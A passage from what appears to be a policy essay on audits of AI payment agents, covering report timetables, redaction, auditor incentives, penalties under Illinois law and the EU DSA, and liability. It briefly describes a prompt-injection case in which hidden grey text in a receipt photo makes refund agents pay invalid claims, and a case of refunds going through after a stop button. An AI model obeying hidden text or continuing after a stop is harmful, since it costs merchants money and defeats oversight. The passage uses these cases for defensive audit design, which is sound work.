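| 11 August | Payments firm | The firm publishes the retest results and any details it withheld until the repair |

The 31 March deadline should apply even if the audit is unfinished. The auditor would mark any incomplete test "unable to conclude" and state who caused the delay. A firm could not then postpone a bad report by sending its records late, and under the rule proposed earlier, the regulator would normally treat a criterion without a conclusion as failed.

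The auditor should send the report directly to the regulator. In Illinois, the developer receives it first and forwards a copy, so the state may not learn of the report until a month later. Direct delivery would also prevent a firm from quietly asking for a gentler version.

Six weeks should be enough to examine a year of refunds because much of the work would already be complete. During the year, the firm would have tested the stop button monthly, and the auditor would have planted faulty requests and held a surprise drill. A regulator could allow a different year-end for deployers whose financial auditors are busy between January and March. Spreading the dates would also help if auditors are scarce.

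Even on this timetable, the public would not learn about a fault from January 2027 until April 2028. The auditor should therefore report dangerous faults to the firm as soon as it finds them. If the agents can still pay any supplier any amount, the firm should remove that permission without waiting for the signed report.

The repair plan should list a cause, a named manager, a date and a test for each material deviation. Suppose queued refunds still reach the bank after someone presses the stop button. The plan could require the head of payments engineering to change the bank connection by 26 May so that it rejects all refunds after a stop. In July, the auditor would fill the queue with 300 test refunds, press the button and check the bank's ledger. A plan to "strengthen shutdown procedures" would be useless because nobody could check it.

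The EU has used a similar sequence with Temu. On 26 October 2026, the Commission accepted the company's plan to correct some of its DSA violations. Temu has four months to carry out the plan and must have an independent auditor check the work, according to Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. The Commission will then decide whether the changes reduce the risk to consumers. This last step matters because a firm can fully carry out a plan that was too weak to reduce the risk.

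### Redaction and the regulator's copy

Illinois lets the developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

The developer decides what to redact, and nobody else has to check those decisions. Even if the state agency or the Attorney General asks for the report, the developer may provide the redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the state has no ordinary way to compare the two versions to find out whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

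The DSA's approach is better because the regulator receives the complete report, even if the company removes material from the public version. Some developers would worry about leaks from a state agency. The agency could address this by reading the full report on the developer's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

Publication can help attackers. Suppose the auditor finds that the refund agents pay any claim if a photograph of the receipt contains a certain sentence in pale grey letters. If the firm published the sentence in April and repaired the fault in June, thieves would have two months to use it. The firm could instead publish: "Text hidden in a customer's photograph could make the agents pay invalid claims. The auditor rated this a material deviation. Repair is due by 30 June." It would add a fuller description in August, after the retest.

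Security researchers similarly often give a company about 90 days to repair a fault before they publish the details, which is roughly the time between the report and the repair deadline in the proposed calendar. If the firm missed the deadline, the regulator could keep the details secret for longer but limit the agents to small refunds until the repair was complete.

Redactions should never remove the criteria, the conclusion on each one, the number of material deviations and their repair status, or the auditor's name. The auditor should also sign a statement that the redactions do not make the published version misleading. This would take little extra work, since the auditor already knows the full text.

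### Whether publication makes auditors timid

An auditor who knows that the public will read a report may soften it because the client might be angry or its customers might sue. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A developer might therefore have its lawyers commission a private trial audit before the official one. This could be useful if the developer fixes the faults found, but the official auditor should ask whether a trial took place and test the same areas independently.

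The platform audits suggest that timidity among auditors is a problem, though they can't show how much of it comes from publication. The auditors may have been equally worried about contradicting the Commission or losing a client. METR also admitted that its concern about discouraging other companies had affected how it wrote its report on OpenAI.

Keeping the reports secret would remove some of this pressure, but the public could not then tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. Critics learned about the 14 gaps in Facebook's audit only because they could read the report. A better solution is to protect auditors from lawsuits over honest conclusions they can support with evidence, and to require a published conclusion in standard wording for each criterion. Auditors would find it harder to describe a failure vaguely if they had to choose between clean, qualified, adverse and unable to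 conclude.

### Penalties

The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit, failing to publish or send a required document, or breaking its own framework. It may also be penalized for a materially false statement about its compliance with that framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If an auditor found three material deviations and the developer claimed "full compliance" in its summary, that claim could itself be a violation.

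These penalties are small for the companies concerned. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are covered, so a first penalty could never exceed 0.2% of revenue. At the DSA's maximum of 6%, a company of that size could pay $30 million. The Commission's fines include €120 million against X in December 2025, €200 million against Temu in May 2026 and €550 million against AliExpress. The Commission bases its fines on its own investigations, so these cases don't prove that the audits led to the fines.

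In Illinois, the penalty for skipping a first audit could be less than the price of the audit. The penalty is at most $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four levels would cost $1 million or more. The developer would also face bad publicity and a lawsuit by the state, and skipping a second audit could bring a $3 million penalty. Still, a law should make avoiding an audit clearly more expensive than having one. A regulator could fine deployers several times the expected audit fee and suspend the agent's riskiest permissions until the report arrives.

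The act sets no penalty for the auditor, even one who knowingly signs a false report. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about an overly lenient audit. General fraud laws might apply, and an accountant could lose a licence. California must at least consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when it writes procedures for suspending its designated auditors, according to the text of SB 813 on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy.

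An audit law should penalise auditors who lie, hide a conflict of interest or sign for tests they never performed, but not those who reach an honest conclusion that later proves wrong. The refund auditor who samples 300 payments may miss a rare fault by bad luck, and a heavy penalty for that would encourage auditors to answer "unable to conclude" whenever they could.

### What a clean report is worth in court

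A clean report does not give a company immunity in Illinois. The act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's rights or remedies. The act doesn't let individuals sue over violations of it, but someone harmed by a developer's model could still sue under ordinary liability law and might use the published report as evidence.

Under California's SB 813, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that somebody performed an audit under a standard identified through that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The rule covers only audits that follow such a standard, and it doesn't mention the audit's result. A court would surely want to know the result too, since otherwise a company could benefit from an audit it had failed.

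Suppose the payments firm receives a clean report on 31 March 2028, and in May a thief uses the refund agents to take $80,000 from a shop in California. The shop sues. If the audit followed a recognised standard, the firm could use the report to show it had taken care. The shop could reply that the auditor never tested the method the thief used, or that the firm raised the refund limit in April. Either reply could greatly weaken the report as evidence.

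An adverse report could hurt the firm more than a clean one helps it. If the auditor had described the same weakness in March and the firm had done nothing, the shop could show that the firm knew about the danger. This gives firms a good reason to carry out their repair plans quickly. It also gives them a reason to avoid voluntary audits, which is one argument for making audits compulsory for the riskiest agents.

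Some companies would prefer a stronger rule under which a clean report protects them from liability. That would encourage voluntary audits, but it would also give companies with something to hide a much stronger reason to hire a lenient auditor. California's compromise seems right while audit methods are this new, because it lets a judge weigh each audit by how thorough it was.
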